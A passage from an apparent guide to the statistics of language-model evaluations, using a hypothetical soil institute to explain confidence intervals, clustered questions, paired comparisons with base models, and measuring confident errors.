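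(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 out of 20, this gives 70% to 97%. The middle of the interval is 84% rather than 90% because the formula in effect adds about two right and two wrong answers to the test. With 200 questions, those four extra answers hardly matter.

A Bayesian interval is calculated differently but gives almost the same result. It starts from an assumption about the true accuracy before the test, here that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *S* right answers to *n* questions, the probabilities of the possible values follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution. For 18 out of 20 this is Beta(19, 3), whose middle 95% runs from 70% to 97%. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

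Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws *n* answers at random from the test's answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

| Result | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 75% to 100% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
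| 110 of 200 | 48% to 62% | 48% to 62% | 48% to 62% | 48% to 62% |

The bootstrap never gives an impossible value, but it fails on a perfect score because draws from 20 right answers contain no wrong ones.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each, they generated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated rate at every size.

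The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

The figure of 92.5% is an average over easy and hard cases. Direct calculation shows that, for a test of 100 questions, the normal approximation's interval contains the true value 94% of the time if the model's accuracy is 50%, but only 88% if it is 95%. The formula therefore works worst for the models that an institute would most like to approve. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives a more extreme case, with a true rate of 95% and only ten observations. All ten will be right 60% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a point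 at 100% and excludes the true value. In Anglin's simulations, the normal approximation's interval contained the true value in 40% of samples, and the bootstrap's in 38%. Adding one invented success and one invented failure before drawing the bootstrap samples largely fixed this problem for the bootstrap.

Miller argues for the simpler method because the central limit theorem applies to any score with a finite variance, provided there are many questions. The same method can therefore handle part marks, groups of related questions and differences between models. For part marks, such as rubric scores, the standard error is √(variance of the scores / *n*). *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative for weighted rubrics. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases.

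Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simpler method works with thousands of questions. They object that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and no worse on a large test. The choice makes no visible difference for the institute's 55%. The institute should still use the Wilson interval throughout, because it will also report results for small groups of questions and for error rates close to zero. Arawjo's simulations also support using the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 questions, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

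### Questions that come in groups

The interval of 48% to 62% is too narrow because the formulas above assume that the 200 questions are independent, but the questions came from 40 reports, five from each. A model that has misunderstood a report on peat soils may get all five questions about it wrong, and the fifth failure then adds little information to the first four.

Suppose that the specialised model's 110 right answers were distributed as follows. The last row shows what to expect if the questions were independent.

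| Right answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Expected if independent | 0.7 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 2.0 |

The model got everything right or everything wrong on 13 reports, where chance alone would produce about three. A clustered standard error takes this into account by treating each report as a unit:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over reports of (right answers − expected right answers)²)

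The expected number of right answers is 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 for every report. A report with five right answers adds (5 − 2.75)² = 5.1 to the sum of squared differences, and one with three adds only 0.06. The sum over all 40 reports is 109.5, so the standard error is √109.5/200 = 0.052, or 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 points from the formula for independent questions. This widens the interval to about 45% to 65%.

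The design effect gives the same result and is more useful for planning. It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*B* − 1)ρ

*B* is the number of questions per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. In the example, ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 questions therefore give as much information as 200/2.2 ≈ 91 independent ones.

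| Correlation within reports | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 48% to 62% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 | 47% to 63% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 91 | 45% to 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 67 | 43% to 66% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 | 40% to 69% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests with grouped questions. The clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on a set of reading exams, 1.9 times on mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3 times on a test with about 16 questions per passage. By the design effect formula, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups of four for the 12 best models. An institute should still estimate the correlation from its own results,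 because it depends on the model and on the reports.

Adding reports helps much more than adding questions about the same reports. If the institute wrote ten questions on each of its 40 reports, the 400 questions would be worth 108 independent ones, only 17 more than before. However many questions it wrote on those reports, they would never be worth more than 40/0.3, or 133, independent ones. Two hundred questions from 200 different reports would be worth 200.

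### When there are few groups

A clustered standard error is an estimate whose sample size is the number of groups. When the groups are a handful of reports, it varies widely from test to test and tends to be too small. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests, confidence intervals based on it contained the true value less often than they should have.

Anglin studied the same problem in text classifiers when each person contributes several texts. With about 30 texts per person and a correlation of about 0.1, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. For samples of 20 people, correcting for the design effect raised this to 93.0%, and also correcting for the number of people raised it to 94.7%.

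The second correction replaces 1.96 with a larger value from the *t* distribution to allow for the uncertainty in an estimated variance. The institute multiplies its equivalent number of questions by (1.96/*t*)² and uses the result in the Wilson formula. For 40 reports, *t* is 2.02, so the 91 questions become 85 and the interval is 44% to 65%. For five reports, *t* is 2.78, and the equivalent number of questions would fall by half.

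A mixed model, in the statistical sense, describes the groups directly. A simple version for the soil test is

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = β + *u*

where θ is the chance of a right answer to a question from a given report, β is the same for all reports, and *u* is higher for easy reports and lower for hard ones. The program assumes that *u* follows a normal distribution and estimates how much it varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model of this kind for experts' ratings of review comments, several of which concerned the same scientific paper.

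Mixed models can handle reports with different numbers of questions, and can include several runs, several language models and the difficulty of each question at once. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three public tests and got narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than with simpler methods. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results on any given table problem were fairly consistent, but some problems were much harder than others. More of the variation on the arguments was between attempts at the same question. A developer would therefore look for the kinds of table problem that are difficult, and try to make the answers about arguments more consistent.

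The extra precision depends on assumptions that are difficult to check with few reports, such as the normal distribution of *u*. Converting β into a percentage also gives the accuracy on a typical report, which can differ from the average over all reports. For a single score from 40 equal groups, the clustered standard error is easier to explain and good enough. A mixed model becomes worthwhile when the institute has several runs or language models to analyse together.

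### When a test finds no serious errors

For serious errors, the institute needs an upper limit on a rate that it hopes is close to zero. Suppose experts find no dangerous advice in 50 answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

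If a model gives no dangerous advice in 50 answers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous advice is 5.8%. A model that gives dangerous advice once in every 17 answers, on average, would still pass such a test about one time in 20.

If a model makes serious errors at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r*, this is close to *e*^(−*nr*), which equals 0.05 when *nr* is about 3. So after *n* answers without a serious error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is 6% for 50 answers and 1.5% for 200.

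This is a one-sided limit, since only a high rate would be a problem. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval is higher because it leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, gives a Wilson upper bound of 5.6% after no failures in 65 cases, where the one-sided limit would be 4.5%. A report should state which kind of limit it uses.

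If experts do find serious errors, the institute needs more answers to support the same limit. The table shows how many.

| Upper limit on the true rate | No serious errors | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 answers | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The institute must choose the number of answers before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299, finds one error and then extends the test to 473. A model with a true error rate of 1% can now pass at either length, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

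Grouped questions also raise these limits. Suppose the institute wants to claim that at most 2% of answers would reduce yield if followed, and finds no such answer among its 200. The limit is 1.5%, which supports the claim, only if the questions are independent. If they are worth only 91 independent questions, the limit is 3.2%, and if each report counts only once, it is 7.2%. The institute can't estimate the correlation from this test, because a test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster. The safest design for this purpose is at least 149 questions, each from a different report.

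### Why subfield scores soon become meaningless

An institute will want to know where its model is weak. If it divides the 200 questions into ten subfields, each has only 20. A subfield with 11 right answers has a Wilson interval of 34% to 74%, assuming the questions are independent. But the 20 questions come from just four reports. With both corrections for grouping, the interval is 16% to 89%, which is too wide to show whether the model is weak in that subfield.

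Comparisons between subfields are even less reliable. Even if the model were equally good at all ten, the best and worst scores would differ by about 34 points on average through chance alone, and by more with grouped questions. Readers would probably mistake that gap for evidence that the model understands drainage but not phosphate.

Larger tests have the same problem in their small categories. Kelly and colleagues' 544 questions include only 18 groups on reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on these is 89%, with an interval of 72% to 100%, and GPT-6.1 Terra's is 74%, with an interval of 52% to 93%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* reports a failure rate of 8 in 35 for one model on one type of question, with an interval of 12% to 39%, and cautions against treating such figures as precise.

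Before the test, the institute should therefore choose two or three subfields where a weakness would change its decision, and write enough questions for each. Anglin calculates that measuring an accuracy of about 80% takes 61 independent questions for a margin of 10 points either way, 245 for 5 points and 983 for 2.5 points. For the other subfields, experts can read the wrong answers and look for a shared cause. Three answers that all confuse gypsum with lime are worth investigating, even though they are weak evidence of the error rate.

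### What to report

Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the number of groups next to every score. The soil institute could write: "The model answered 55% of 200 questions correctly (95% interval 44% to 65%, allowing for the 40 reports they came from; one run per question)." It should also state which users' questions the score is meant to represent, how it calculated the interval, and the correlation it found within reports. Next to the score, it should also give the number of serious errors and the upper limit for that number.

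If the test contains a larger share of serious questions than real enquiries do, the weighted score needs its own interval. Its standard error is

SE = √(sum over groups of (share of real enquiries × SE of the group's accuracy)²)

In the earlier weighting example, scores of 80% on routine questions and 50% on serious ones gave a weighted score of 77%. With 100 independent questions of each kind, the interval for that weighted score is about 70% to 84%. The interval for the serious questions alone is 40% to 60%.

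The institute should also keep the grade for every question, labelled with its report and run. Without these records, nobody can check the correction for grouping or find the questions on which two models differ.

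## Comparing the specialised model with its base model and with general models

The soil institute's specialised model scored 55% and its base model 60%. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranges overlap widely. But both models answered the same 200 questions, and comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their totals. The institute also has to choose its comparison models carefully, because a specialised model can score higher than one plausible choice and lower than another.

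### Three comparisons for three decisions

| Specialised model compared with | What the result shows | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Its base model | Whether the extra training helped | Whether to go on training models this way |
| The best general model available | Whether the specialised model is the right tool | Which model to offer to advisers |
| A general model that can search the field's documents | Whether training is needed at all | Whether to pay for training or for a good document search |

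Specialised training can improve a model without making it the best choice for a user. On the Olympiad problems used by Lama and colleagues, AstroSage 70B averaged 0.33 points per problem, compared with 0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a general model of the same size, and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. The extra training may well have helped, but an astronomer with a difficult calculation would still have been better off using GPT-5.5. Lama and colleagues caution against judging specialised training by the gap to GPT-5.5, because AstroSage's developers started from a weaker model. The same training applied to a newer base model might produce a much better adviser.

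The best available general model depends on the institute. If its soil data must stay in the building, the fair comparison is with the best general model it can run on its own machines. The result goes out of date, so the institute should repeat the comparison when strong new models appear.

For the comparison with document search, a program searches the institute's reports for passages related to the question and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The specialised model should get the same search, or the institute won't know whether an improvement came from the documents or from the general model. Staff should also record how often the search found the right report. The 200 test questions make searching look easier than it is, because each has an answer in one of the institute's reports. The separate set of enquiries that no report answers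 will show what the models do when the search finds nothing useful.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

Whether AstroSage 8B's result counts as a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. The model's average score of 0.10 in the astronomy study is 0.083 above Llama 3.1 8B but 0.020 below Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Lama and colleagues report a gain of 0.083 for AstroSage 8B and a loss of 0.037 for AstroLLaMA 3 8B, another specialised astronomy model. The two models' scores are only 0.017 apart, although the reported changes make it look as if one model's training worked and the other's failed. The reported differences imply that the study compared AstroSage with Llama 3.1 8B and AstroLLaMA with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

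The proper baseline for AstroSage is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model that AstroSage came from, but the study used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct instead. Llama 3.1 8B has not been tuned to follow instructions and may just continue the text of a question, so beating it partly shows that AstroSage can hold a conversation. Llama 3 8B Instruct belongs to an earlier generation. The loss of 0.020 is also tiny, at 4 points in total over 204 problems.

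Medicine has a similar case. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with their base models. One of the ten, Clinical-Camel, beat its base, Llama 2 70B, on seven of eight sets of questions about clinical notes. But Llama 2 70B had no instruction tuning, and it often needs examples in the prompt to answer in the right format. When the team repeated three of the sets with three worked examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel did better than Llama 2 70B on none of them and worse on two.

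### A separate prompt for each model

A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model separately. When they used worked examples, they tried up to 11 formats with 10 sets of examples and picked the combination that scored best on questions outside the final test. The formats differed in details such as whether asterisks or hash marks accompanied the word "Question".

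The choice of prompt could reverse a result. When the medical model Clinical-Camel and its base model both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel did significantly better on 54.5% of the medical knowledge tests and significantly worse on none. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel did better on none and worse on 36.4%.

Jeong and colleagues also measured the combined effect of two shortcuts, tuning the prompt for the medical model only and counting any higher score as a win. With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Part of that rise occurs because almost every tie becomes a win or a loss without a significance test. But developers had been taking similar shortcuts. They report that none of the nine papers that introduced the medical models had tested for statistical significance,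 and three had not compared the model with its base.

The soil institute should use the extra questions it wrote for adjustments to tune its prompts and settings, such as the amount of reasoning. Each model should get the same number of attempts, and these should include any format that its developers recommend. The settings for each model should be the ones the institute would use if it adopted that model. The institute should then fix the prompts and settings before it runs the 200 final questions.

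### The paired test

The institute's records show how the two models did on each question:

| | Base model right | Base model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model right | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Specialised model wrong | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The models had the same result on 150 questions, so only the other 50 can show which is better. To calculate the difference, the institute scores each question +1 if only the specialised model was right, −1 if only the base model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average is

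*d* = (20 − 30)/200 = −0.05, or −5 points.

The square of each score is 1 on the 50 questions where the models differ and 0 on the rest. The variance of the scores is therefore the share of disagreements minus the square of the average:

variance = 50/200 − (−0.05)² = 0.2475

The standard error is √(0.2475/200) = 0.035, and the 95% interval is −5 ± 6.9 points, or about −12 to +2.

The exact McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 30 would then be about 0.20. This is the *p*-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

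Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would give a wider interval, ±9.7 points. But many questions are easy for both models or hard for both, so their results are correlated, at about 0.5 in the example. Pairing the answers by question removes this shared variation, which halves the variance of the difference.

A *p*-value of 0.20 does not show that the models are equally good, because the specialised model could be as much as 12 points worse or slightly better. But the interval makes it unlikely that the extra training raised accuracy by more than about 2 points. If the institute had decided beforehand that only an improvement of at least 5 points would justify the cost of training, it could now conclude that the training was probably not worth it.

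The calculation still assumes that the questions are independent, but they are grouped into 40 reports. To account for this, the institute can use the clustered standard error from the previous section, replacing the number of right answers per report with the difference between the two models' numbers of right answers on that report. If the differences have a correlation of 0.1 within reports, the interval widens to about −13 to +3.

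### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the base model really is 5 points better. Would a test of 200 questions show it? To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences vary around the true one, and they fall more than 0.84 standard errors short of it 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

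*d* = 2.8 × √((*D* − *d*²)/*n*)

Here *D* is the share of questions on which the models disagree. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × (*D* − *d*²)/*d*²

With *D* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is 7.84 × 0.2475/0.0025, or about 776 questions. With 200 questions, the chance of detecting the difference is about 30%. If each model answered a different set of questions, the institute would need about 1,530 questions per model.

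The number of questions needed depends heavily on how often the models disagree. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 460 questions if they disagree on 15% of them and about 1,250 if they disagree on 40%. Grouped questions raise all these numbers. With five questions per report and a within-report correlation of 0.1, a requirement of 776 questions rises to about 1,090.

Many teams have only 50 or 100 test questions. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied how well such small tests rank models. Using the results of hundreds of models on four large public tests, they checked whether small sets of questions drawn from each test put pairs of models in the same order as the full test. For each set size, they looked for the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the order matched at least 80% of the time.

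With 10 random questions from MMLU, that gap was 20 points. Better ways of choosing the questions reduced it to as little as 3 points, but they relied on the results of up to 300 earlier models on the full test, which an institute with a new test doesn't have. With about 250 questions or more, random selection worked about as well as the other methods on the three larger tests, and the gap was 2 points or less.

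Small tests are particularly poor at separating similar models, such as a specialised model and its base. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro. On a test of 25 questions, two models had to differ by at least 5 points to be ranked reliably, but 51% of the pairs differed by less.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a much lower standard than finding a significant difference, since a coin toss ranks them correctly half the time. The formula above also works for ranking if 0.84 replaces 2.8. The table assumes that the questions are independent and that the models disagree on a quarter of them.

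| Questions | Gap ranked correctly 80% of the time | Gap found significant 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 776 | 1.5 points | 5 points |

A test of 50 to 100 questions can therefore show that one model is far worse than another, and it can hint at which of two closer models is better. But it is too small to establish that specialised training has improved a model by a few points.

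### What earlier comparisons found

The medical study remains one of the most careful comparisons with base models, though its models, built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, are now old. With three worked examples in the prompt, Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models on three sets of questions about clinical notes. Across these 30 comparisons, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7%, significantly worse in 56.7% and tied in 16.7%. On medical knowledge, where they could compare seven of the models, the medical model did significantly better in 12.4% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2% and tied in 49.4%.

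All the questions had fixed answers. The three sets on clinical notes asked whether a statement followed from a note, or what an abbreviation stood for. Jeong and colleagues accept that medical models might do better on open-ended questions. They also found a benefit from medical training after fine-tuning both models in each pair on a test's own practice questions. On medical knowledge, the medical models then did significantly better in 53.8% of comparisons and never significantly worse, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

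In materials science, Cheung and colleagues tested three specialised models and several general ones on their MSQA questions. GPT-4o graded the long answers, and its grades matched those of human experts about 77% of the time.

| Models | Long answers judged correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|
| Three specialised models | 0.2% to 19.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and a distilled DeepSeek R1 (small general models) | 46% to 60% |
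| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 (large general models) | 66% to 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the distilled DeepSeek R1, with document search | 85% to 87% |

Three small general models with a document search did about as well as Grok 3, the best of the large models, did without one. A fourth small model, Phi-4-mini, improved by only 5 points with the search. This is good evidence that searching can replace a great deal of training, but the test favoured searching because the documents included the papers the questions came from, so the answer was always available.

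On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, the specialised models scored between 9% and 28%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain scores that low, so the models must often have failed to answer yes or no at all. Cheung and colleagues suspect that the models had become too closely fitted to their training tasks. One model, LlaSMol, kept wrapping chemical names in the special tags it had learned for writing molecules. Such a model may still be good at the chemistry tasks it was made for, but it can't give advice.

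Herron and colleagues also found that general models scored well above science models in their SciTrust 2.0 tests. GPT-4o graded answers to open-ended questions in four sciences, giving four science models average scores between 0.25 and 0.49 and three general models between 0.60 and 0.95. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, which may have favoured models that answer similarly.

Neither study can show whether specialised training helps, because neither compared each specialised model with its base model. Two of the models in SciTrust 2.0, Galactica and FORGE, have no base model because their developers trained them on scientific text from the start. The results do show that several published science models were poor choices for open-ended questions in 2025.

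### Does scientific training make models less factual?

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven specialised models with their base models on open-ended writing. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each about a different concept, divided equally among five broad fields from engineering to the humanities. Most of the concepts came from widely cited review articles. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words from memory, then listed references to support it. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar as points of reference.

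The team used five automatic measures. Two check each paragraph claim by claim, one against the original article and the other against web search results. The third looks up the references in CrossRef, a register of publications, to see whether they exist. The fourth rates the assertiveness of the wording from 1 to 6. The fifth is the average probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word it wrote, which indicates the model's confidence in the text.

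| Measure (median) | Nine general models | Seven specialised models | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the article | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported by web search (eight models tested) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Valid references | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Assertive wording | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Probability of each word or piece of a word | 88% | 86% | 0.36 |

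Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning makes models less factual, and that the specialised models sound more certain while being less certain internally. The averages differ in the direction they describe, but the effects are small. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.15 would mean that a random paragraph from a general model would score better than a random one from a specialised model 54% of the time.

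All five differences have *p*-values below 0.001, but these come from treating thousands of paragraphs as separate observations. That is reasonable for a claim about these particular models, but a claim about scientific fine-tuning in general rests on only seven specialised models from four families. The averages also include two general models, both versions of Llama 2, that are not the direct base of any specialised model in the study. Comparing each specialised model with its own base, as the table does, therefore gives better evidence.

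| Specialised model | Claims supported by the article | Valid references | Assertive wording | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | Lower | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| SciLitLLM 7B | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| SciLitLLM 14B | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| S1-Base 8B | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| S1-Base 32B | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| SciTulu 7B | No clear change | Lower | Higher | Lower |
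| SciTulu 70B | No clear change | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The decline in valid references is the most consistent result. If fine-tuning had no general effect, all seven models would move in the same direction only one time in 64. But models from the same family share training data and methods, so they are not independent, and four families would all move in the same direction one time in eight. Part of the decline is due to shorter lists of references. The score combines the share of references that are valid with the number of valid ones, up to five, so a model that gives two real references and no false ones scores 0.57 out of 1. SciTulu 70B gave about two references per paragraph, while its base model gave five.

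The finding about certainty is much weaker. Token probabilities fell in the four smaller models but rose in the three larger ones. Only two of the seven, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, were both more assertive and less certain than their base models. An institute should check whether its own model has this fault rather than assume that it does.

OpenScholar also did better than its base model when the team checked claims by web search, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.60. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think this is probably because OpenScholar was designed to search a collection of 45 million papers. However, they describe the task as writing from memory and don't say that this search was turned on.

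The measures need checking too. In a human study, two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged each of 958 claims from GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. They agreed only modestly on whether a claim was true (κ = 0.30). The web-based measure agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.27), but they had used the same search results as evidence. The measure based on the review articles agreed with them little better than chance (κ = 0.05). Web search also turned up some poor sources, and the site it used most often in the arts and humanities was Facebook.

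None of those 958 claims came from a specialised model. As the grading examples showed, a judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, so the small differences in supported claims could partly be due to grading errors. The check on references is more trustworthy because it agreed with a person on 90% of 115 references from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

All 18 models also received the same prompt, and some performed badly with it. SciTulu 7B often just copied the two example references. Tailoring the prompt to each model would probably have changed some results. Still, no measure showed a general improvement from scientific training, and a developer who claims one for a new model should have to demonstrate it.

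### Why extra training can lower accuracy

Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest several explanations, which their study was not designed to test. One is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new text adjusts the parameters that store what the model learned earlier, and can overwrite it.

A model may also learn the new facts poorly. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts led models to fabricate more or taught them little, possibly because this kind of training rewards a model for stating things it has no basis for, and the model then does the same on other subjects. Errors in the training data would make these problems worse.

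Models learn style more easily than knowledge. Scientific papers tend to use assertive language, so a model can learn to sound like a paper without learning when that confidence is justified. The more assertive wording in four of the seven pairs fits this explanation, but the other three pairs don't.

Specialised training can also fail to help because the base model was already trained on the same literature. Jeong and colleagues note that most of their medical models were trained mainly on PubMed, a public database of medical papers, and that general models' training data often includes the same papers.

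The soil institute can look for these causes in its own results, starting with the 30 questions that only the base model got right. If many of them need arithmetic or general chemistry, the specialised model has probably forgotten some of what the base model learned, and mixing general text into the training data may help. If it garbles details from the training reports, such as giving the right phosphate rate for the wrong crop, it has learned the facts poorly, and a document search would be a safer way to supply them. To look for an effect of style, the experts can compare the wording of the two models' answers to the 60 questions that both got wrong.

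### The case for a specialised model

Specialised training sometimes helps. AstroSage 70B scored 0.07 points more per problem than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, or 15 points more in total over 204 problems, which is an improvement of more than a quarter on the general model's score. Lama and colleagues don't give a paired interval for the gain. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of about ±0.09 around the gain, so the interval would include zero, but a paired interval might well exclude zero. Training on the exact kind of task that users bring can help far more, as it did for the small Llama model in the data-analysis test.

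Besides offering privacy and lower running costs, a specialised model stays the same until the institute changes it. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, and the institute would then have to test the replacement before relying on it.

However, these advantages come from running a model locally, so they also apply to downloadable general models such as GPT-OSS 120B, which beat AstroSage 70B on the Olympiad problems. The soil institute's base model is the same size as its specialised one, so it is just as private, costs about the same to run and can be kept unchanged just as easily.

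For the soil institute, the case for the specialised model depends on the 20 questions that only it got right. If most of them concern regional recommendations absent from the base model's training data, the training may have helped on that topic, even though it did not raise the overall score. Because the institute noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, it would need to confirm the pattern with new questions on regional recommendations. It would also need to check whether the base model does just as well when it can search the same reports.

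## Measuring how often the model is confidently wrong

The soil institute's specialised model scored 55% and its base model 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. One model might still make more confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence or no sign of doubt, and that difference would matter more to farmers. An adviser who gets a hesitant answer will probably check it, but an answer that sounds certain gives no reason to. The institute therefore needs to count each model's confident errors.

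Researchers often count confident and hesitant mistakes together. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, the usual term for a language model's plausible but false statements. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 authors who answered a survey agreed that researchers should separate such errors from expressed uncertainty.

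### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text, and a model may write "95%" mainly because such figures are common in its training data. The result also depends on how the tester asks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then estimates the chance that the answer is right. As the title suggests, models tend to be too confident in answers presented as their own.

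A second method uses token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each word or piece of a word it writes. The average over an answer can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. If a model gives a probability of 99% to each of 16 words in a recommendation and 40% to the number of tonnes, the average is still 96%. Token probabilities also depend on phrasing, because a model may give a high probability to one rate but split the probability of the verb between "spread" and "apply".

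A tester can also ask the same question ten times and count how many answers recommend the same thing. This measures consistency, so it misses errors the model makes every time.

Finally, a person or a judge model can rate how certain the wording sounds. Users see the wording even when they see no percentage, so it has the most direct effect on whether they check an answer.

These readings can disagree because they measure different things. A model might recommend 7 tonnes of lime without reservation, state 95% confidence when asked, give the token "7" a probability of 55%, and recommend 7 tonnes in only six runs out of ten. The SciFactCheck study reported that specialised models had more assertive wording but lower token probabilities on average, though most individual pairs did not show this mismatch. The readings also pick up different errors. Kim and colleagues found that methods based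 on a model's wording were best at flagging answers that expressed doubt and worst at flagging persistent confident errors.

The institute should choose its main measure before the test, so that it can't pick the one that favours its own model. It should also record the wording of every answer.

### The same accuracy with different confident errors

Suppose that the institute asks both models to state their confidence, and that each model only ever states 95%, 75% or 40%.

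| Stated confidence | Specialised model: questions | Right | Base model: questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 84 (70%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| 75% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| 40% | 30 | 6 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 110 (55%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |

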